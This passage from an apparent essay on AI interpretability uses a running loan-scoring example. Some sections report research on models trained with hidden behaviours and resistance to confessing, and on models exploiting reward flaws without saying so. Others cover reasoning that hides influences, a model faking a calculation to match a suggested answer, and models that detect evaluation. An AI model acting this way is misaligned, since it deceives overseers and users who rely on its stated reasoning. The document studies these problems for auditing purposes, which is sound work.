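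The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group better resembles a future model with a hidden aim that nobody put there. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is also unclear whether success in these games carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

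In one example of a successful search, the agent investigated models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. When a tool made these models write the user's messages instead of their own replies, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how a model treated staff from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. In other cases, the agent had the evidence but still failed to form the right hypothesis.

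Several of the 14 behaviours are more like habits than objectives. For example, a model can become drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on without pursuing any goal. The success rates therefore measure how well the agent finds hidden tendencies. An objective that leads to different behaviour in different settings may be harder to find.

*Diff Mining* also studies the 52 false beliefs, using an open copy of the experiment. It looks for traces of what a model learned in later training by examining differences in the model's word predictions. It found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, and different texts revealed different beliefs. Spanish text, for example, produced words for colours, which matched the false belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. The words are only clues to an objective, so someone still has to work out that "chocolate"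 and "rojo" belong to the same one.

Automated audits can also give very different results for the same model. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) examines Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to bring out a particular behaviour and AI judges score that behaviour from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour raised the average score for reward hacking in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the test that the transcripts came from was enough to produce most of the increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor didn't know how to bring out the behaviour.

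### Whether a learned system has one objective

These audits have a right answer because somebody trained a particular objective into the model. Other systems may not have a single objective to find. Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour is also fundamentally difficult because, as *Learning from Failures* (2025) states, infinitely many reward functions can account for the same behaviour.

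Some of these differences are harmless. Doubling every weight and the cut-off, for example, would not change the lender's decisions. Other differences matter a great deal. Suppose that every earlier borrower who paid on time in the first year also repaid the whole loan. A score that predicts early payments would then fit the records as well as one that predicts full repayment. The two scores might differ only when someone with an 18-month job contract applied.

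More testing can distinguish such candidates, but only if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour alone may not identify the objective of a model that can detect when it is being evaluated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that behaviour also leaves some doubt about how an agent represents the world, so it is hard to tell whether the maze agent favoured keys or misunderstood them.

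Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. They consider a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or simply to stop being hungry. Following Dennett, they hold that several of these descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts behaviour successfully in its own context. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This experiment is weak support for so broad a claim, since running the networks on examples from both tasks might well have revealed which task each had learned.

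The point about the mouse is sound, and there may be no final answer about how finely to describe an aim, but some descriptions are still false. "It selects the patients who need most care" was a poor description of the health-care algorithm because it failed for Black patients in particular. "It selects the patients who will cost most" held for both Black and white patients.

The workshop defines interpretability by what stakeholders can understand, so a reasonable description of a system's objective includes the distinctions that matter to the stakeholder. For example, an applicant whose job ends in 18 months has reason to care whether a loan score tracks early payments or full repayment. The difference between a mouse wanting a particular piece of cheese and wanting any cheese matters only to someone who might swap the cheese.

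For a learned system, the definition should therefore ask for both the objectives people chose and an account of what the system in effect pursues. Developers and deployers can state the training formula, the stand-in and the purpose because people chose them, even if it is unclear what the system pursues. An account of what it pursues is a hypothesis, so stakeholders need to know which cases support it and where it fails. If the system in effect pursues several things, as the maze agent did with the goal and the key, the account should include them all and describe when they conflict. If no known account predicts the system's behavior in the cases a stakeholder cares about, that stakeholder does not yet understand the system's objective, even if the developer has clearly published the training formula.

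## Understanding the reasons for a system's behaviour

A loan applicant may know exactly what a lender's score is built to predict and still not know why the lender refused the loan. The lender could explain the refusal in several ways, some of them true but misleading.

### Causes, rationales and justifications

The draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines a cause as any circumstance that can lead to a given decision. A cause can be an input's value, an interaction between inputs, or a step in the decision process. For the refused applicant, both the debt of 12 and the cut-off of 40 are therefore causes. A rationale identifies the causes that actually affected the decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for it.

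Suppose the lender also has a written policy against lending to anyone who has moved house in the past year. The applicant moved five months ago, so the lender cites the policy in its letter. The policy would be enough for a refusal, but the formula has no term for addresses. If the applicant waits seven months and reapplies with the same income and debt, they will have 13 months of credit history and a score of 60 − 36 + 13 = 37, and the lender will refuse them again.

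Under ISO/IEC's draft, this letter would count as an explanation, because the "reasons" in its definition of explainability can be either rationales or justifications. The letter would not meet the workshop's stricter definition, because an applicant who has read only about the policy doesn't understand why the system refused them. The applicant would still want to know about the policy, since it could block the loan even if their score were higher.

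*Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it*, a 2023 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that a company has little motivation to reveal the actual reason for refusing a loan, because applicants could then make the smallest change that reverses the prediction. The company may prefer to give a justification instead, and if several true ones are available, it can choose the least informative.

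### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. The letter about moving house is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a few unusual borrowers in the lender's records caused the 500 trees to treat a debt of 9 more harshly than a debt of 11, a letter stating this would be faithful but would sound like a mistake.

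Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility themselves, but they need some access to the system to judge its faithfulness. ISO/IEC's draft also defines "behavioural accuracy", which is how well the outcomes an explanation implies match the system's actual decisions. Behavioural accuracy is easier to measure than faithfulness but is weaker evidence of understanding. For example, the loan officer's belief that the lender refused anyone with debts above a third of their income had high behavioural accuracy for months.

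### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 24 months of credit history, and so scores 80 − 30 + 24 = 74. The refused applicant scored 30, which is 44 points lower.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference × weight | Share of the shortfall |
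|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −10 × 2 | −20 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | 2 × −3 | −6 |
| Credit history | 6 | 24 | −18 × 1 | −18 |
| Total | | | | −44 |

These shares are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with the average applicant and replaces the average values with the refused applicant's, one at a time. If income changes first, then debt, then credit history, the score falls from 74 to 54, then 48, then 30. If credit history changes first, then debt, then income, it falls to 56, then 50, then 30. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes across all six possible orders. In the loan formula, income lowers the score by 20 points in every order because its effect doesn't depend on the other inputs, so its average is also 20.

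Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the popular tool based on these values. They derived the rule in the table, weight × (value − average), for linear models with independent inputs. They also proved that only one way of assigning additive shares meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

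The method is less settled than the proof makes it look. According to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), there are many Shapley values, which differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation. For example, the explanation depends on the point of comparison. If the applicant is compared with the average applicant, the main reason for the refusal is income. If the comparison is with borrowers who only just passed, as in the earlier example of a US refusal letter, the main reason is credit history, and income counts in the applicant's favour. If it is with an applicant who has zero for every input, income contributes +60. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros comparison can be counterintuitive, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, and considers the average a reasonable choice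 for linear models.

All these attributions are faithful to the formula, so the lender needs to state in its letter which comparison it made.

### Ambiguities in the tree ensemble

For the 500 trees, the order of the changes matters. For example, one very small tree might refuse an applicant only if their income is below 35 and their credit history is shorter than 12 months, while another refuses if either condition holds. Both approve the average applicant and refuse ours.

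With the first tree, lowering the average applicant's income makes no difference until the credit history falls too, so the last input to change gets all the blame. The second tree puts all the blame on the first input to change. Averaged over the possible orders, income and credit history each get half the blame in both trees. But an average income would have been enough for approval by the first tree and not by the second, and someone who sees only "half income, half credit history" can't tell which case applies to them.

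Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, 2024) trace this kind of problem to the way SHAP merges an input's own effect with its interactions, and recommend reporting the two separately. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the first tree has no separate effect from either input and an interaction of −1. The second has an effect of −1 from each input and an interaction of +1, because the two effects add up to −2 but a refusal lowers the outcome by only 1. Separate reporting distinguishes the trees but is harder to read, since three inputs can produce seven terms and 20 inputs can produce more than a million.

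Correlated inputs create another ambiguity. Calculating a share requires an assumption about the inputs that haven't yet been filled in. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two main methods. The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The observational method draws them from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. The two methods give the same shares when inputs are independent.

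The observational method can give a share to an input that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index and found that the method still gave body mass index a share, because it was correlated with inputs that the model did use. In the loan example, suppose applicants' ages perfectly predicted their credit histories and neither was related to income or debt. Age would then get 9 of credit history's 18 points, although the formula doesn't include age.

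Chen and colleagues tested both methods on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model an input's interventional Shapley value is by definition the change produced by setting that input to its average. In a simulation where the response to cancer drugs depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational method found more of those 40. They conclude that the choice depends on whether people want to understand the model or the real-world relationships behind the data, which seems right. A refused applicant is asking about the model, but an auditor who suspects that the score tracks age might learn something from the observational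 method.

The interventional method also has a weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. The trees might have to score someone with a very high income, a large debt and no credit history, even though the lender's records contain nobody like that. Their score would be close to arbitrary but would still affect the applicant's shares. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) reports that popular methods assume independent inputs, which are rare in real data, and that their users often overlook textbook warnings about this.

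An explanation also depends on the software that produces it. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two decision trees that compute exactly the same function. The "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for trees, ranked their inputs differently. Liu and colleagues prove that this version can stay wrong however much data it has. The algorithm uses a tree's layout only as a shortcut for estimating averages, so the difference in rankings does not help applicants understand how the system reached its decision. Filom and colleagues worked at Discover, a US lender that has to give refused applicants its main reasons. Two applicants with identical finances and identical refusals could receive different reasons because of a tree's layout, even though the layout does not affect the decision.

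A lender that retrains its model may also get a different ranking of which inputs matter most. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order all at once. In their example, income and the debt-to-income ratio can swap places as a credit model's top factor about half the time, depending only on a random number used in training. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties.

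Averaging explanations over 25 models suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the refusal came from one particular model and the average could give a reason that this model barely used. If the main reason really changes with every retraining, the lender should look into the model before working on the explanation.

### What feature attributions cannot reveal

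Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove more generally that a person who uses certain attribution methods to infer how a model behaves may do no better than someone who guesses at random. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average, and linear, meaning roughly that if a model is a sum of simpler parts, its attributions are the sums of the parts' attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

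The two small trees show why. Suppose someone sees the equal shares and has to say whether an average income would have led to approval. The shares are the same for both trees, so the person must use the same strategy for both. If they answer "yes" 70% of the time, they will be right 70% of the time about the first tree and 30% about the second. With any strategy, the two success rates add up to 100%, as they would with a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a rich enough class of models always contains pairs like this, which have the same attributions at one point but behave in opposite ways around it.

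Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem limits what people can conclude from attributions that do satisfy the requirements. It proves that people can't tell from the numbers alone whether attributions are informative for a given model, but not that they are uninformative for every model.

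Some ways of understanding a model still work despite this result. The loan formula is unaffected because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere, so anyone who knows that an income gap of 10 took off 20 points can work out the weight of 2. A model's gradient, the slope of its output at a given point, still shows whether a very small change to an input will raise or lower the output. Someone with a specific question can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues found could outperform more complicated attribution methods.

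Other researchers have responded by changing what an attribution is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing the output to groups instead. For both small trees, the lender could then truthfully say that income and credit history together led to the refusal. This doesn't suggest to the applicant that each contributed half, but it still doesn't distinguish the trees. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. The theorem therefore doesn't cover its method, but that doesn't guarantee that people can infer more from it. A lender would also have to explain why the shares no longer added up to 44.

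Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and their own, more modest recommendation is a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An auditor could use such a checklist, but most applicants could not.

### Whether written reasoning reveals what drove an answer

A language model can produce an explanation that is much easier to understand. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. This text reads like a rationale for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model used.

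In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

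The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that earned a high reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

A lender that used a language model to read applications could run into the same problem. Suppose a file contains a note from the branch manager, "I have doubts about this one," and the model recommends refusal after several sensible paragraphs about a short credit history. The lender deletes the note and reruns the model several times, and it recommends approval each time. The paragraphs justified the refusal, but the note was at least part of the rationale for it.

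The hint experiments are good evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit an important influence, but weaker evidence that what it does contain is false. A model can copy a suggested answer without any intermediate work, so there may be little to write down. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested hints that took several steps to use and found that the models' reasoning nearly always showed those steps. Written reasoning may therefore be a more reliable record of what a model had to work out than of other influences on its answer.

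Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

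Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after they corrupt an essential step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. The paper reports the conclusion that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that it also depends on how a cue about the user's preference reaches the model. A single percentage such as 25% therefore describes a model's faithfulness under one set of conditions. For example, the manager's note might appear in the reasoning when it is in the application but not when it is in the system's instructions.

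How well people understand a system's reasons also depends on which text they read. Many reasoning models produce a private draft followed by a final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where the two differ in openly available models. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the drafts may be more faithful than the answers. At a lender, an auditor might find the manager's note in the draft, but the applicant would normally receive only the final answer.

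### Tracing computations inside a model

Researchers can examine what a model computes instead of relying on what it writes. In circuit tracing, they try to identify the internal components that contributed to a particular output. *ADAG* (2026) defines a circuit as the part of a model's computation that is relevant to the output of interest.

Raw components of a language model are hard to interpret, so researchers first build a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using a larger number of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a kind of number. The researchers then draw a graph from the prompt through the active features to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of each connection as

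*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is how active the first feature is and *w* is its influence on the next one. The loan formula works the same way, with a debt of 12 and a weight of −3 contributing −36. In a language model, there can be many such connections in sequence.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so the model's account justified the answer, but it did not describe how the model had reached it.

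In a more worrying case from the same study, the researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it that they had got 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce that answer. The response therefore repeated the researchers' answer without independently checking it.

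Traces also need checking, because the replacement model only imitates the original. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another therefore applies to them too. The researchers mainly checked their traces by altering features inside the original model and seeing whether its output changed as the graph predicted. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trace of one sum also doesn't establish how the model handles every sum.

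In 2026, researchers tried to make tracing more useful for checking explanations. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* builds a compact graph for individual sentences of a model's reasoning, so that researchers can look for mismatches between the written steps and the internal ones. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* describes the computation in words for the same purpose. *ADAG* groups related features, then uses one language model to propose a description of each group and another to score the descriptions.

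This automation is probably necessary, since few people can read a graph with hundreds of nodes. But it turns the trace back into fluent text written by a language model, which was the original problem, so the score is essential. A description such as "this group detects short credit histories" is useful to an auditor only if it correctly predicts when the group will be active and if suppressing the group changes the model's recommendations.

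### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

People also give false reasons for what they do, often sincerely. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. A loan officer influenced by dislike of an applicant's manner may likewise believe that the decision was based on credit history.

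Some people conclude that it is unfair to demand faithful reasons from machines. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes the related argument that, in science, requiring full transparency from AI systems before trusting their outputs might be unusually and perhaps excessively demanding.

People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, but it doesn't follow that we accept unfaithful reasons from them. The requirement that a reason be true is the same for people and machines. When an officer refuses a loan by personal judgement, the official commentary on US credit rules requires the stated reasons to relate to factors the officer actually reviewed. A lender that found invented reasons in an officer's letters would not accept the difficulty of introspection as an excuse. Because people's accounts are unreliable, institutions also keep records, require second signatures and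 compare an officer's decisions across many applicants.

A lender can reasonably check automated explanations more than an officer's. It can rerun the trees thousands of times in an afternoon with one fact about an applicant changed, but it can't ask an officer to forget the applicant and decide again. It also has more reason to check, because one officer's mistaken account affects that officer's customers, while a fault in the software that writes the letters could mislead everyone the lender refuses.

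Peters's argument is stronger against a demand for complete explanations. Nobody expects a loan officer to describe the activity of their neurons, and a refused applicant has no use for the equivalent from a model. The applicant needs a few reasons that actually affected the decision, and the lender can give those while leaving out a great deal.

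## Understanding how different inputs lead to different outcomes

A person can know why a system refused one request and still be unable to predict its next decision. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, lists this kind of prediction among the aims of explanation, because users need some idea of what a system might do in unforeseen circumstances. Weller mentions an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies in tests but relies on snow in the background. Someone who knows about the snow can predict that the classifier will mistake a husky on a ski slope for a wolf, an error that the test results alone would not lead them to expect.

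### Prediction, contrast and change

The workshop's clause about different inputs covers three abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Simulatability is a person's ability to work out what a system will output for a given input. With the loan formula, anyone who can do basic arithmetic can predict that a customer with an income of 25, a debt of 2 and 12 months of credit history will score 50 − 6 + 12 = 56 and get the loan.

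Miller's survey reports that people's "why" questions usually call for a contrastive explanation (why this outcome and not that one), even when they leave the alternative unstated. The answer depends on that alternative. Suppose the refused applicant's neighbour has the same income and debt but 20 months of credit history, and so scores 44. If the applicant asks why the lender approved the neighbour and not them, the answer is the neighbour's extra 14 months of credit history. If they ask why the lender refused them instead of offering a smaller loan, their figures are irrelevant because the formula has no term for loan size.

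A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the outcome to change. The comparison with the neighbour doesn't show this, because the neighbour had 14 more months of credit history when 10 more would have been enough. An applicant who reads "with 16 months of credit history, we would have approved you" knows one counterfactual but can't predict what the lender will decide about anybody else.

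The formula supports all three abilities. The 500 trees rule out only prediction by hand.

### The nearest change that leads to approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals with every automated decision, favourable or not. In one of their examples, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, but not how the model works.

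They treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Write *x* for the original application, *x*′ for an altered one, *f* for the model, *y*′ for the desired output and *d* for a measure of distance between applications. The task is to find the closest application that gets the desired output:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

In practice, they turn the requirement into a penalty:

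arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first part is large when the altered application's score is far from the desired score, and the second is large when the altered application is far from the original. The computer looks for the best *x*′, raises λ to penalize a miss more heavily, and repeats this until the score is close enough. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's weights to fit fixed records, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the application.

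The refused applicant has a score of 30 and needs 40. An income of 35 would be enough (70 − 36 + 6), as would 16 months of credit history (60 − 36 + 16) or about 3.3 thousand euros less debt (60 − 26 + 6). Which of these is closest to the applicant's current situation depends on how the lender measures distance.

| Measure of distance | Nearest change |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, with money in thousands of euros | Debt down by 3.3 thousand |
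| Sum of the changes, with money in euros | Credit history up by 10 months |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the input's typical spread | Income up by 5 thousand |
| Straight-line distance, with money in thousands of euros | Income up by about 1.4 thousand, debt down by 2.1 thousand and credit history up by 0.7 months |

The first two rows differ only in the units for money, which should not affect the advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest the measure in the third row as a sensible first choice. It divides each change by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. The table uses assumed typical gaps of 12 thousand euros for income, 3 thousand for debt and 16 months for credit history. The rise in income then counts as 5/12, or 0.42, compared with 0.63 for the longer history and 1.11 for the lower debt. Using the sum of the changes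 also tends to produce advice that alters only a few inputs, so the letter is shorter than with the mixture in the last row.

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using straight-line distance changed the grade average to 8.4, although American averages normally go up to only about 4. With the measure they recommend, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

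### Changes that people cannot make

For the two black students among the five examples, the smallest change that would have altered the network's prediction included being white. This is useless as advice, but it is important evidence that the prediction depended on their race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged proves much less, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

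A lender therefore has to know what the applicant wants the explanation for. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to hear about the inputs they can't change, while someone who wants to reapply needs to hear about the ones they can. The refused applicant would have to wait ten months to build up enough credit history, and may lose the house in the meantime. Reaching an income of 35 would take a pay rise of a sixth. Paying off 3.3 thousand euros is quickest, but people who apply for loans often don't have that much spare.

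Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering what the person can change. The lender still chooses which ones to offer, and Weller warns that an organisation can choose to suit its own goals. A lender that wants to discourage this applicant from reapplying could mention only the pay rise.

Asking a language model for its own counterfactual is convenient but so far unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make yes-or-no predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease, then asked each model to change the input so that its prediction would be reversed. The datasets were small enough for the researchers to get a prediction for every possible input, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

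With no further instructions, the models usually suggested changes that reversed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested one too small to reverse the prediction. On the income data, the share of changes that reversed it fell from 97% to 36% on average, so a person who followed this advice would usually get the same result. No model found the smallest effective change more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

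### When a true counterfactual misleads

Even a correct search can find several equally good answers. Suppose the lender measures each change by the points it adds to the score. Each of the three single changes then counts as 10, and so does any mixture that adds 10 points, such as an income of 32, a debt of 11 and 9 months of credit history (64 − 33 + 9 = 40). Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest offering the different results as a set. For a small formula, the lender could instead print the weights and let the applicant find a mixture that suits them.

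A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the rest constant, which people often can't do because inputs affect one another. Suppose the applicant's six months of credit history come from a credit card. They pay off 3.4 thousand euros and close the card, and the lender now counts their history from a newer account opened two months ago. The lender's letter was true, but the score is now 60 − 25.8 + 2 = 36.2, and the lender refuses them again.

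Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats inputs as independent. They argue that accurate causal models are extremely hard to build and to explain to the public, and that independence is a sensible assumption when people use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data. For example, a clerk who mistypes an applicant's debt doesn't change the applicant's credit history. This is a good defence for checking records, but it doesn't cover advising people on what to do next, which they also propose.

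The advice can also depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Suppose the lender's analysts could have used a second formula, 3 × income − 5 × debt, which classifies as many earlier borrowers correctly as the first. It also gives the applicant 30 points (90 − 60), so the lender would refuse the application under either formula. Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

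| Change by the applicant | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history of 16 months | 40, approved | 30, refused |
| Debt of 10 | 36, refused | 40, approved |
| Income of 35 | 40, approved | 45, approved |

The letter should describe the formula the lender uses, so "16 months" would be correct. But the applicant would then wait ten months because of a choice the lender couldn't settle from the repayment records. An auditor who knew about the second formula could reasonably ask why the lender preferred the first. The lender could also favour advice that works under both formulas, such as earning the higher income.

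Retraining has a similar effect over time. Wachter and colleagues intend their advice to reflect the current model, which the lender may replace before the applicant returns. If the lender refits the formula and the weight on debt goes from −3 to −4, an applicant who has built up 16 months of credit history will score 60 − 48 + 16 = 28, which is lower than before. The applicant took a statement about what would have happened as a prediction. The lender could honour its advice for a stated period. It could also recommend aiming well above 40, but some applicants would then wait or pay for longer than they need to.

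### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In "forward" tests, the students studied examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. In "counterfactual" tests, they saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the output after a change to that input. They made each set of predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them.

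Two details of the design make the results more trustworthy. In the forward tests, the students never saw an explanation for the input whose output they had to predict, since some explanations give the answer away. The researchers also included equal numbers of cases the model got right and wrong, so that students couldn't do well by giving the correct answer instead of predicting the model's.

One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Without explanations, the students predicted 69.7% of outputs correctly in the forward tests and 63.1% in the counterfactual ones. Across 2,166 responses and five kinds of explanation, only two gains were statistically significant. LIME, which imitates a model around one input with a simple linear formula, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points. Explanations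 that compared the input with a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. Hase and Bansal tested for 20 such gains, and about one would appear significant by chance. But the margins of error were wide, so some of the other explanations may have helped too.

A true explanation may not help people predict how a model will respond to a changed input. In one case, the model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for that rating. Students then had to predict the rating when the review began "A teary film" instead. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover the altered one. The model's rating changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this.

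The students also rated how well each explanation showed them the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. A combination of four kinds of explanation was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

### Language models and altered questions

The same kind of test works for language models, which can explain their own answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

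Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as the share of such expectations that prove correct. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. It didn't correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its answers easier to predict.

To find out how much an explanation helps, researchers also need to know how well people predict without one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant's notes show how an explanation can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous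 jobs, and the participant inferred that it would call police officers' work dangerous.

When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, average gains were much larger, at roughly 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On questions people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. This low agreement is a serious limitation for newer and larger experiments, most of which use models as predictors because they are cheap.

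The most favourable of these is Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two respects. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Because there is less room to improve when predictions are already good, the researchers also calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

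(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

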